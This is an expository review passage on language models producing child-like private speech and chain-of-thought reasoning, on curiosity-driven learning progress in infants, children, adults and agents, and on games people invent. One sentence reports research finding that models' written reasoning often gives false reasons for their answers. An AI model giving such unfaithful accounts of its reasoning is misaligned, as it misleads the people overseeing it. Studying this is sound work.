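A language model can produce something like a child's private speech with no special training. In *Private speech*, researchers in Melbourne told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that it was a three- or four-year-old in a room with playing blocks on the floor and no one to talk to. They ran eight trials, four for each age. In each, the model gave twenty short replies, with its own earlier replies as the only new input. The researchers then removed stage directions, such as walking over to the blocks, which left 509 utterances, including "Ooo, blocky!"

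They sorted these into ten categories that psychologists use for children: exclamations, nonwords, descriptions of the task or surroundings, descriptions of oneself, evaluations and encouragement, plans, commands to oneself, questions and answers, transitions such as "okay, next", and everything else. They then compared how common each category was with how common it was in two groups of children. The correlation was 0.01 with 32 children in a 2003 study by Winsler and colleagues, and 0.93 with 18 Turkish children in a 2021 study by Uçar and Sofu. A correlation near 1 means that the categories common in one group are also common in the other, and a correlation near 0 means no such relation.

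The researchers attribute the gap to the task. Winsler's children had to build a copy of a model with an adult's help, while the Turkish children played freely, as GPT-4o was in effect told to do. The two groups of children hardly resembled each other either (correlation 0.13). This explanation is reasonable, but the groups also differ in language and country, and the studies are nearly two decades apart. The researchers could have tested it by telling GPT-4o to build a copy of a given model and checking whether its talk became more like that of Winsler's children.

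The 0.93 correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Descriptions of the task or the surroundings made up 48.8 per cent of GPT-4o's utterances, and they were also much more common among the Turkish children than among Winsler's. With only ten categories, one this large largely determines the correlation. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o describes so much because it learned from text whose writers had to set the scene for absent readers. That cannot be why three-year-olds describe their blocks, so the similarity may have different causes in the two cases. GPT-4o also stayed on the subject, with no utterances in the leftover category, which held 20.6 per cent of what Winsler's children said.

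The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have been writing a story about a small child alone in a room, an objection they call the "prompt paradox". It seems to me decisive against reading the 509 utterances as the model's private speech. They count as private because the prompt set up a scene with nobody there to hear them. There were also no real blocks, so the talk had no activity to guide. The trials do show that GPT-4o, like a novelist, can write a plausible monologue for a child at play.

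To address the objection, the researchers gave an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, lists of 100 to 300 items and the prompt "Now recall the list in order", which did not mention self-talk. The model added remarks on the long lists but none on lists of seven, which the researchers liken to children talking more when a task is hard. But two of the remarks they quote, "as best you can" and "of the alphabet", simply finish the prompt's sentence when placed directly after it. Another, "its a more challenge", fits their interpretation better, but they call the test exploratory and do not say how often such remarks appeared.

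### Whether a model's reasoning is inner speech

Newer language models produce self-directed speech by design, writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. At first, users had to ask for this. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Developers have since trained models to do it without being asked, often in text that the user never sees.

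*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens this hidden text to the inner monologue that people report. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it with thinking out loud, in which the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The second comparison seems better, because the model generates the text word by word and uses it as input, even though the user cannot see it. In Vygotsky's terms, the hidden text is closer to private speech than to the silent, condensed inner speech that develops later.

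In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a language model alone lacks too much to be a mind, including lasting memories and goals, but that it can do for a larger system some of what inner speech does for a person. His examples include a Google robot called Inner Monologue. Programs that recognise objects and detect whether an action succeeded add sentences to a running text, and a language model reads the text and adds the next step. When the robot failed to lift a block and learned that it was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one. This is a small case of self-directed language changing a goal, though a person had set the larger goal in the original instruction.

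Buckner treats inner speech as one strategy among several and does not claim that reasoning requires it. He cites a study in which people who reported little inner speech did worse than others at judging rhymes and remembering words, but about as well at switching between tasks. Because he allows for other strategies, his position is hard to refute.

In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory (2024) asked a close relative of the first ChatGPT questions that a person could plausibly answer only by first saying something silently, such as whether two words rhyme. According to *Private speech*, the model answered that it had inner speech, and it passed some of the tests. But its answers about invented words were inconsistent, and its reasons contradicted one another. Mann and Gregory concluded that the model's behaviour is not enough to credit it with inner speech, because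 such a model predicts the next word. The inconsistent rhymes are good evidence about that model. The appeal to next-word prediction is weaker, because it describes what the model was trained to do and leaves open what happens inside it. The test also suits newer models poorly, because they can write out their working before answering, which raises the question of how that writing affects the answer.

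Written reasoning seems to do more than one thing for a model. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on model reasoning, models use their written steps as an external memory. Researchers have found, for instance, a component that uses "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". But Buckner also describes experiments in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to print rows of dots instead of reasoning. With the dots, the models reached 94 to 100 per cent accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without them. The dots mean nothing, so the benefit must come from the extra computation. Like MIMIC's random vector, the dots show that an agent can gain from a slot for speech without using its content. The models were specially trained to use the dots, however, so the experiments don't show that ordinary reasoning text works this way.

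Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the chain of thought a model writes often gives false reasons for its answer. The text can still count as self-directed speech, since people's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong too, but it is not a reliable record of the model's thinking.

*MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025) applied the idea to long conversations. Between turns, a language model writes notes to itself on the user's goals, its own reasoning and what it should remember, then condenses them into a short first-person narrative that guides its next reply. For example, a user might mention a trauma involving avalanches and, several topics later, ask about a backcountry skiing trip. Across seven models, the average rate of handling such cases correctly rose from 69 to 84 per cent. The notes and narrative together beat either alone for six models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with the narrative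 alone, at 87 per cent against 82. Hsing draws on inner speech theory to predict that a first-person narrative should help more than a third-person one, but removing whole modules cannot test this because it does not isolate the effect of using the first person.

Some systems have something closer to silent speech. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model feeds its internal vector back into itself as a "continuous thought" instead of turning it into a word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told models to think about a particular word. In earlier Claude models, a trace of the word remained in the network's last layer, just before output, while in more recent ones it had faded by then. The recent models can apparently represent a word internally without being about to output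 it, though this is still far from silently telling oneself what to do next.

### Where the words come from

MIMIC's controls, the rows of dots and Hsing's separated modules all bear on whether self-directed language is useful. So far it often is, partly because of its content and partly because it adds input and computation. None of this work tests Vygotsky's claim that such language has a social origin, because a test would have to vary where the words come from.

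MIMIC's comparison between captions and clusters comes closest to testing whether language from a social partner helps an agent. Captions from outside the agent worked better than clusters derived from the demonstrations themselves. But there were only eight clusters, and GPT-4o, which wrote the captions, was hardly a social partner. It captioned recordings in batches and never responded to the agent's difficulties, so "scaffolding" is a poor name for its captions.

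Language models learn nearly everything they can say from people, so their self-directed text is social in a sense. But they learn it from what people wrote to one another, not by working through problems with someone. They also don't follow the order in Vygotsky's account, in which some practical intelligence comes before speech. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) applies that account to machines and argues that text completion resembles "primitive thinking", which uses words for their effects but not yet to represent things. Whether or not that is fair to current models, a system that starts with fluent language and learns to act later is poor evidence about children, who learn to act before they speak fluently.

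In implicit chain of thought, a student model learns to reproduce the internal states of a larger teacher model that is reasoning in words, so that the student can reason without them. This resembles internalization in the developmental sense more closely than most techniques given that name, but the teacher does not adjust its reasoning to the student, and the aim is to save computation.

Engineers could test the social claim with the captioners that Colas and colleagues describe. One robot would learn from a partner who comments on what it has just tried. An identical robot would learn from the same number of equally accurate comments about recordings of other robots. Both would then caption their own attempts and practise alone. If interaction with a partner matters in the way Vygotsky thought, the first robot should guide itself better. If the two do equally well, only having the words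 mattered.

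## Curiosity and the choice of which goal to pursue

An agent that can talk itself through a task still has to choose the task. A robot in a playroom has already mastered some of the goals open to it and cannot yet learn others, so practising at random wastes most of its time. Children face the same problem. Psychologists have long held that learners prefer tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. A newer claim is that they prefer whatever they are getting better at, however hard it is. The two claims usually predict the same choice, so only certain cases can distinguish them.

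### Moderate difficulty and learning progress

To measure learning progress, an agent records whether each attempt at a goal succeeded. It then compares its success rate over a recent window of attempts with its rate over the window before, and takes the size of the difference, ignoring the sign. In the simplest scheme, its chance of choosing a goal is proportional to that goal's learning progress:

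$$LP_i = \left|\, s_i^{\text{recent}} - s_i^{\text{earlier}} \right|, \qquad p_i = \frac{LP_i}{\sum_j LP_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate on goal $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of choosing that goal next. A preference for moderate difficulty can take a similar form if the agent weights each goal by $s(1-s)$, its recent success rate times its failure rate, which is largest when it succeeds half the time. Suppose the playroom robot has four goals:

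| Goal | Success rate, earlier to recent | Learning progress | Share of practice, by progress | Share of practice, by moderate difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.01 | 5% | 7% |
| Reach the top shelf | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Stack two blocks | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% | 46% |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 46% |

Both rules favour stacking, neglect the shelf, and nearly neglect the block the robot can already push. They differ on the coin. The robot gets heads half the time and always will, so a rule based only on difficulty treats the coin as a perfect challenge and gives it almost half the robot's practice. The rule based on learning progress drops the coin because the robot never gets better at it. This is the main argument for using learning progress, since many things in the world are unpredictable and can't be learned.

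Ignoring the sign of a change in success rate matters when a skill decays. If later training lowers the robot's success rate at pushing from 0.96 to 0.70, a rule that favors only improvement will steer it away from pushing just when it needs practice, while a rule that favors large changes in either direction will steer it back. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) make this case in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* against a signed formula that some psychologists use, and call for new experiments to find out which version people follow.

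The proportional rule also has weaknesses. It never chooses a goal with no progress, so the robot would not discover that it could now reach the shelf unless its designers made it choose some goals at random. Progress is hard to measure over a few attempts. Between two windows of ten tosses each, the coin's success rate will differ by chance by an average of 0.18, nearly as much as the real gain in stacking. Windows of a hundred tosses cut this to about 0.06, but the robot then takes longer to detect that it has started to improve.

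Researchers proposed this signal for machines before anyone looked for it in people. Oudeyer (2015), in *Open challenges in understanding development and evolution of speech forms*, traces it to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and to work on robots by Oudeyer's own group in 2007. He describes a learner that controlled a model of the human vocal tract and chose what to practise by how much its predictions and control were improving. It first learned to produce voice, then varied unarticulated sounds, then babbled in something like syllables. It turned to imitating others only after that, when imitation began to offer it much progress. Infants go through a similar sequence. But the vocal tract makes some sounds harder than others for any learner, so another signal might have produced the same order.

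### What holds an infant's attention

Infants cannot choose among tasks, but they can look away from what they are shown. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed animations to 42 infants aged seven and eight months. In each animation, a patterned box opened and closed, sometimes revealing a toy. The probability of the toy appearing ranged from 0 to 1 across animations, and each animation ran until the infant looked away for more than a second.

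The researchers measured how surprising each event was with a statistical model of an ideal learner, which starts with no information about the odds and updates its estimate after every event. The surprise of an event, in bits, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that event. If the toy has appeared four times in a row, the model's probability of a fifth appearance is 5/6. Another appearance then has a surprise of 0.26 bits, and an empty box has a surprise of 2.58 bits.

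Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when it had about a 42 per cent chance of occurring (1.25 bits). The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049), but it was considerably larger in a second experiment with 30 infants and three boxes. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences in children and adults, so the pattern is probably real.

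Kidd and colleagues scored each event by its surprise, so their curves cannot separate a liking for moderate surprise from a liking for learning, and they do not show that infants want difficulty for its own sake. A box that reveals a toy half the time, like a coin toss, keeps producing events with about one bit of surprise, close to the infants' favourite level, even when there is nothing left to learn about it. An infant who likes moderate surprise should keep watching, while one who likes learning should lose interest once she has a fair idea of the odds.

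A task from Radboud University in the Netherlands can. A shape appears in the middle of a screen and then in one of four places, and it favours one place 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. The researchers calculate how far each appearance changes what an ideal learner believes:

$$\text{information gain} = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The sum runs over the four places, with $p_i$ the learner's probability for each place before the event and $q_i$ the probability after it. Suppose all four start at 25 per cent, the shape appears at top left, and the learner then gives that place 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. The surprise is 2 bits, but the information gain is only 0.08 bits. Late in a sequence, a shape in an odd place can be very surprising but barely change the learner's beliefs.

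In the first study to use the task, published in 2020, information gain was a better predictor of how long eight-month-olds looked than surprise or predictability. A follow-up, *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), again found that infants looked longer when there was more to learn (p = 0.002), with no effect of surprise (p = 0.37). They also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable. The follow-up included infants from the original study as well as new ones, so it is only partly independent evidence. The two studies favour the view that infants attend to what they can learn from. Information gain is closely related to learning progress, but it measures a change in beliefs rather than an improvement in performance.

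De Boer and colleagues also gave 60 of these children an intelligence test at three and a half. In a flexible statistical model, how closely each infant's looking had followed information gain accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in IQ. Their preregistered linear model showed no significant relation (p = 0.27), and the link appeared only in the most curious third, about 20 children. The finding needs to be replicated in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

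### Children and adults who choose for themselves

*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which four-year-olds played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen with three cartoon characters. Each character hid behind a hedge according to its own noisy pattern, and the child guessed where it would come out. Children could switch characters at any time and got no reward for a good guess. The researchers recruited 102 children and analysed data from the 87 who had played enough with every character. They measured learning progress as the drop in a child's error from one guess to the next, and used a model to estimate how much progress each child could expect with each character.

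When children switched characters, they tended to pick those they had played with least and those on which they could expect to make more progress. A step up in expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.02 to 1.99. The size of the expected error had no detectable effect on their choice. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, had found that both progress and novelty also influenced adults' choices.

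The children's result is fragile. The interval barely excludes no effect, and the children did not improve on average over a session of about four minutes. Some improved and others did not, so for many of them "progress" between one guess and the next must have been mostly luck. Children who learned well were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. The paper gives contradictory accounts of the weaker learners, reporting in one passage that they stayed when progress was high and in another that they left.

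The largest study with adults is by Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. It took its measure of progress, including the absolute value, directly from work on artificial agents. Online, 382 people guessed which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. The monsters came in four families:

- In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the food.
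- In the next, one feature decided it and another was a distraction.
- In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features together.
- In the last, the food was random, so nobody could do better than guess.

After 15 compulsory rounds with each of the four families, people played 250 rounds with whichever families they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as they could about all four and warned them of a test. They gave the other 186 no aim. The group expecting a test spent 37 per cent of its rounds on the random family. The other group spent 23 per cent there and favoured the easiest family, with 33 per cent. In the first group, 88 people mastered all three learnable families, and 52 in the second group did so without being asked.

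Ten and colleagues then asked what would best predict each person's next choice. They gave every family a score:

$$U_i = w_{PC}\, PC_i + w_{LP}\, LP_i$$

$PC_i$ is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 rounds with that family, and $LP_i$ is the absolute difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. A person is more likely to choose a family with a higher score. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ separately to each person's choices. After a penalty for complexity, a model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone or one of random choice for 71 per cent of people in the first group and 74 per cent in the second.

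This is decent evidence that people keep track of their progress, but weaker evidence that they seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many people must have steered away from families where their performance was changing. Of those who did follow progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, against 35 per cent of those who simply chose whatever they were getting wrong, largely because the second group kept returning to the random monsters. But the researchers sorted people into these types by their choices during the game, and fast learners have more progress to follow, so the comparison cannot show that following progress made them learn more.

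The study also does not settle the disagreement over the coin. With two foods to choose from, guessing is right half the time, so the random family had the same flat success rate as the coin. But 50 per cent was the worst anyone could expect in this game, which made the random family the hardest of the four, not a moderate one. The model also could not represent a preference for moderate difficulty, because its difficulty term could only favour easier or harder families. The analysis of the four-year-olds has the same gap. A better test would offer ten foods and a family that picks the same favourite half the time and a random food otherwise. Someone who spots the favourite and always guesses it will be right 55 per cent of the time and have nothing left to learn. People drawn to moderate difficulty should then stay with that family, while people drawn to learning progress should leave.

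The hypothesis that people follow their own learning progress developed in an unusual order for an idea linking child development and machines. Engineers first built agents that learned well by following progress, and psychologists then designed experiments that could have shown people ignoring it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* also traces the hypothesis to artificial intelligence and robotics. The evidence about people comes from the experiments, not from the agents' success, and it supports part of the hypothesis.

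### Children, adults and agents in one game

In these experiments the researchers wrote the list of activities, whereas in ordinary play people also make up their own goals. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary play by using Crafter, a simplified game in the style of *Minecraft*. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, fight monsters, and die if they neglect food, water and rest. The researchers explained the buttons, set no goal, showed no score and let people play for up to 20 minutes. They recruited 51 children at a museum but found the game too hard for the younger ones, so they analysed only the 26 aged eight and over, along with 24 adults.

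They also trained three kinds of learning agent for a million steps, with 13 agents of each kind, and used a random player as a baseline. NovelD earned reward for reaching the edge of what it had explored, and APT for reaching varied situations. The third kind earned reward for the game's achievements, such as collecting an item or building a tool. They scored the people and agents on those achievements and on how much of the map they covered. Adults beat both curiosity-driven agents on every score, and the agents needed over a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar results.

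The study's main purpose was to see which measures of curiosity go with good exploration. It compared three:

- Entropy is the variety of situations a player has been in, $H = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in situation $s$. A player who divides her time equally among four situations scores 2 bits, and one who never leaves the first scores 0.
- Information gain here means trying what one has seldom tried. After $N$ tries of an action in a given situation, a player has accumulated $\log(1+N)$. The first try therefore adds $\log 2$, and the tenth adds only about a seventh as much. The study averages these gains over a player's steps.
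- Empowerment is how far a player's actions determine what happens next. Formally it is $\max_{p(a)} I(S';A \mid s)$, the most information that the choice of action $A$ in situation $s$ can carry about the next situation $S'$. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four do nothing, or the results are random, it is 0. The researchers estimated it from each player's own record and added it up over all situations.

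Children and adults with higher entropy and empowerment also had higher achievement scores. Information gain had no consistent link to achievement, perhaps because a player can collect plenty of it by pressing every button everywhere, though most presses do nothing. This differs from the infant studies, but they used "information gain" to mean a change in beliefs, and here it is closer to a count of tries. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later, which would let research on people inform the design of agents, but they did not train an agent this way.

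The correlations do not show that people were seeking variety or control. Some of the link is built into the measures, because the researchers counted the contents of a player's bag as part of her situation. A child who makes her first pickaxe therefore gains an achievement and enters a new situation at the same moment. Agents trained only on achievements ended with about as much entropy and empowerment as NovelD, although they were not rewarded for either, so a player who simply wants a pickaxe could also score high on both. Many players already knew this kind of game, as 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played *Minecraft*. The study did not measure learning progress, so it does not show whether these players followed it.

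### Children who said their goals aloud

Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves, with transcripts from 17 children and 23 adults. Children talked about twice as much as adults, roughly 16 words a minute against 8. Children who talked more tended to do better, but among the reported measures this link was statistically significant only for empowerment. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the result when it reports significant links between children's performance and how often they talked to themselves. Adults who talked more tended to do worse, but this link was significant only for entropy.

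The researchers then used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to label each remark as a goal, such as "I need meat!", a question, both or neither. They kept only people with at least five remarks, which left ten children and twelve adults. Goals made up 21 per cent of the children's remarks and 10 per cent of the adults'. Children with a higher share of goals among their remarks reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8 (p = 0.005). The researchers found no such correlation for the children's questions, or for the adults' goals or questions.

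The correlation of 0.8 is high, but with only ten children the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not adjust the p-value for the number of comparisons they made. Getting further could also lead children to state more goals, rather than the reverse. One remark in the list of goals, "now I can get some stones", sounds like a child who has just made the tool for it, and a child who gets further has more such things to say. Prior experience could also produce the link, because a child who already knows that a pickaxe takes wood can both say so and make one.

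The children's ages make this result harder to interpret. They were eight or older, past the age when private speech usually peaks. In the comparison of 5- to 17-year-olds described earlier, only the youngest did better when they talked more. The Crafter result may differ because the analysis looked at what the children said as well as how much, or the sample of ten may be too small to be reliable.

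## The goals people make up in play

Children at play set themselves goals that an experimenter would be unlikely to think of, such as going down a slide backwards or crossing the dining room without touching the floor. Theories of learning explain little about where such goals come from. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, point out that computational theories often take goals as given, even though a learner's goal shapes how it represents situations, actions and rewards.

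In *Play*, Schulz (2025) loosely defines play as willingly going to trouble that seems unnecessary, for goals particular to the player. If that is right, children should take the short route to something they need but often choose a longer one in play.

### Going the long way round

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch one thing because the experimenter needed it and another as part of a game. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and others hanging on the wall, the highest of which children could reach only by jumping. Another room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet.

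When the experimenter said she needed the stickers, all 19 children who heard the request went straight to the box. When she suggested a game of getting the box, 12 of 19 went the long way, nearly all of them along the spiral. Six went round it twice, and one went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back so that she could go again. The result was weaker for the pencils: 13 of 19 took one from the wall in play, but so did 7 of 19 who were only helping, a difference that was not statistically significant by itself.

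Once the children had chosen the harder way, they acted systematically. Every child who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational", meaning that the child changes what counts as a gain or a cost, then pursues the new aim efficiently.

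They found a similar pattern when children had to search. A ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. The single drawer therefore had a 50 per cent chance of holding it, and each of the twelve had about a 4 per cent chance. A second version used a toy with two buttons and a toy with eight, one of which played music. The children first searched because they needed the ball or the music to make another toy work, and then played hide-and-seek with the other set of materials.

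| Children who took the costlier option | When they needed the object | In play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching, ages 4–5 | 7 of 38 (18%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| Searching, ages 4–5 | 9 of 40 (23%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Searching, ages 4–5, repeat study | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Searching, age 3 | 17 of 29 (59%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |

About three-quarters of the four- and five-year-olds could say which search was easier, so most of them were not choosing the larger space by mistake. The three-year-olds chose the larger space either way, and only 12 of 29 could identify the easier search, so their choices are weak evidence about play.

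The fetching experiment is more convincing than the search experiment. In the search experiment, play always came second, and the experimenter asked a different question, about where the child wanted to play. Hide-and-seek with one drawer is also hardly a game, because there is only one place to look. That may be why the difference was large for the drawers but weaker for the buttons, where even the smaller toy left something to find.

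Chu and Schulz also set the goal in both experiments. They put the spiral on the floor and told the child to get the stickers, so the child invented only a way of getting them. They acknowledge this, and they predict that children would also play with the reward, for example by running faster for thirty points in a made-up currency than for a part that makes a toy work, but neither experiment gave children the chance to do so.

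Calling the children rational raises another problem, because an observer can make almost any behaviour look rational by supposing that the child wanted to behave that way. The claim is informative only because the children could have wandered off the spiral or flailed at the pencils, and didn't.

### What a foolish goal might be good for

The child who went round the spiral five times already knew how to walk and could have learned little from doing it. Chu and Schulz conclude that neither outside rewards nor the usual intrinsic ones, such as learning progress, fully explain this kind of play. They propose that children find it rewarding to think up problems and solve them, whether or not they learn anything.

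Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that such goals are useful. A person could have endlessly many ideas, and trying them at random seldom gets anywhere. Looking only where one expects to learn something is better, but it misses whatever one does not yet know to look for. A goal, even a silly one, gives the thinker a way to sort ideas. If a child has to cross a room without touching the floor, she can judge a chair, a cushion or a tray by whether it will help her across. She may notice that a cushion slides on tiles, which is still useful to know after she has lost interest in the game.

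There is some evidence for the middle step. The doctoral thesis *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* reports, from experiments with adults and with children aged four to six, that both groups endorse speculative and even implausible ideas, mainly because they judge a new idea by how well it answers the question at hand. The last step, that people end up with better ideas, remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers could have some children invent obstacles for themselves while others complete the same tasks directly, then give both groups an unfamiliar problem. Play might also persist for other reasons. Chu and Schulz mention dolphins, which blow bubble nets to catch fish and may go on blowing bubbles when there are no fish.

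A simpler explanation is that children make easy tasks harder because they like a moderate challenge. Fetching stickers from a box is trivial for a five-year-old, and the spiral makes it harder. In *Fun isn't easy*, Chu, Goddu and colleagues report that children choose more difficult options when playing for fun than when trying to win. This rules out a general preference for difficulty, but leaves open whether children at play want the challenge, the learning or the freedom to set their own terms. Chu and Schulz lean towards the last, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun.

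### Ninety-eight games for one bedroom

To study invented goals directly, researchers have to let people invent them and find a way to compare the results. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues built a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and asked people to explore it and make up a single-player game. Participants described any setup, the play and the scoring in ordinary English, and could then try the game and revise it.

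Adults invented the games in this study. The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The games are evidence about how adults play in a child's room, and comparing them with children's games would require another study.

The researchers translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs. A program of this kind takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. The following example, in simplified notation, is a game in the style of those people invented:

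```
SETUP   the bin is on the bed
HIT     once:  player holds ball, player is on rug
        hold:  ball is moving, player is not holding it,
               player is on rug
        once:  ball is still, ball is in bin
MISS    as HIT, but in the last step the ball is not in the bin
SCORE   3 × HIT − MISS
END     when HIT + MISS = 10
```

"Once" means that a condition must be true at some moment, and "hold" means that it must stay true for a stretch of time. A player who throws four balls and gets two of them in has 3 × 2 − 2 = 4 points.

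Designers often give agents instructions such as "grasp the red ball". As a program, this instruction is one line that checks whether the player is holding a red ball, so a single look at the room shows whether the robot has succeeded. A single look is not enough for the throwing game, because a ball in the bin might have been thrown from the rug or dropped in by a player who walked over. The program therefore has to track how far the player has got through the three steps, and a robot learning the game would need that information along with its view of the room.

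The rug has the same role as the spiral on the carpet. Dropping the ball in the bin is easier than throwing it, and the rule is meant to prevent that.

The program also has a loophole. A player whose throw is going wide can step off the rug while the ball is in the air. The throw then fits neither pattern, so it neither loses her a point nor counts towards her ten. A person who noticed this might add a rule, call it cheating or decide that the dodge makes a better game, but the program can only apply the rules it has.

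Davidson and colleagues broke all 98 programs into structures, each consisting of a time word such as "once" or "hold" and the condition that follows it. They ignored which object was involved, so holding a ball and holding a block count as the same structure. They found 126 structures. The five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, and three of those are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the structures, 63, occurred only once.

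The researchers take the common structures as evidence that people reuse parts, and the rare ones as evidence of creativity. The first conclusion is sound, though people who have all seen the same bin and balls will naturally invent similar games. The second is weaker, because the 63 rare structures make up only about 12 per cent of uses, and most samples of language contain many rare items. In many books, for example, around half of the different words appear just once.

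People also used common sense without being asked to. They threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. One person who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, because it would not fit inside.

The 98 translations are only limited evidence that programs can represent human goals in general, because the researchers required every game to have a score, left out six unclear games and two that were too complex, and extended their programming language whenever a game did not fit it. They admit they do not know how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

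### A program that invents games

Davidson and colleagues then built a generator for new games, which has two parts. The first is a score for how human-like a game is. The researchers describe each game $g$ by 89 numbers, $\phi(g)$, covering such things as its length, whether its parts refer to one another, and whether players in the simulated room had ever managed what it demands. The score is a weighted sum of these:

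$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

To find the weights $\theta$, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part of its program with random but grammatical code. Training adjusted the weights so that the originals scored higher than the copies.

The second part searches for variety, because searching only for the highest score would produce one typical game over and over. The generator keeps an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different mix of ingredients, such as two kinds of throwing and no stacking. It repeatedly picks a game from the archive, changes it at random, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs in. It keeps the new game if the cell is empty or if the new game outscores the one already there. The search starts from random programs, not from the human games.

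The 98 human games fell into only 47 of the 2,000 cells. The researchers could therefore compare the human games with generated games from the same cells and with generated games from cells with no human game. A hundred people each rated three games of each sort for fun, creativity, human-likeness and four other qualities, without knowing which was which.

Games from the same cells as human games did not differ significantly from the human games in their ratings on any of the seven qualities. Games from the other cells seemed less human-like, harder to understand, and less fun to play or watch. The researchers dropped the ten lowest-scoring of these games from the analysis, which probably narrowed the gap.

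The difference probably comes from the ingredients. A generated game in the same cell as a human one has a mix of ingredients that some person thought went together, though it is not a copy. In the other cells, the search had to combine ingredients that nobody had combined. In one such game, the player throws golf balls and also places blocks, two unrelated tasks. The score was trained to tell human games from damaged copies of them, so it was probably a poor guide to games unlike either. It also favoured typical games. Raters found higher-scoring games more human-like and more fun, but less creative.

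The researchers' word for the first result, "indistinguishable", is a little strong. The raters often disagreed with one another, which makes real differences hard to detect. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had also rewritten every game in plain English before the raters saw it, which may have removed differences between human and generated games.

Davidson and colleagues found that their generator produced worse games when they removed its checks on physical feasibility, its checks on whether a game's parts fit together, or the step that combines two games into one. People's games show signs of all three abilities, but the experiment tested only the generator, and people may make up games differently.

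### Trying a game out in the head

The bedroom generator evaluates a game by its resemblance to human games, but a person inventing a game can also imagine playing it. Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, looked for signs that people do this in 484 board games, each invented by a different person recruited through Prolific. The inventors first rated noughts and crosses and ten variants without playing them, then made up a new game that they would find fun. In one of the invented games, the first player wins with three in a row diagonally, and the second with three in a row vertically or horizontally.

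Collins and colleagues used two estimates for each invented game. $P(g)$ is how likely a language model finds the game, given those the inventor had just seen. $U(g)$ is how much fun it should be, according to a program that plays it against itself as a beginner would and checks whether it is balanced, rewarding to think about and of reasonable length. They combined the two:

$$f(g) = \log P(g) + \theta\, U(g)$$

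The probability that someone invents $g$ is proportional to $e^{f(g)}$. If $\theta$ is zero, people only produce variations on what they have seen. If $\theta$ is positive, a game that is one point more fun than an equally familiar game is $e^{\theta}$ times as likely to appear.

The version that included fun fitted the invented games better. The program also estimated that the invented games were more fun than the original ones. Collins and colleagues call this preliminary, and it does not show that people play games in their heads. The researchers saw only the games that people submitted, not the ones people thought of and rejected. Inventors could also sense which rules sound fun without imagining any moves, a possibility the researchers plan to test.

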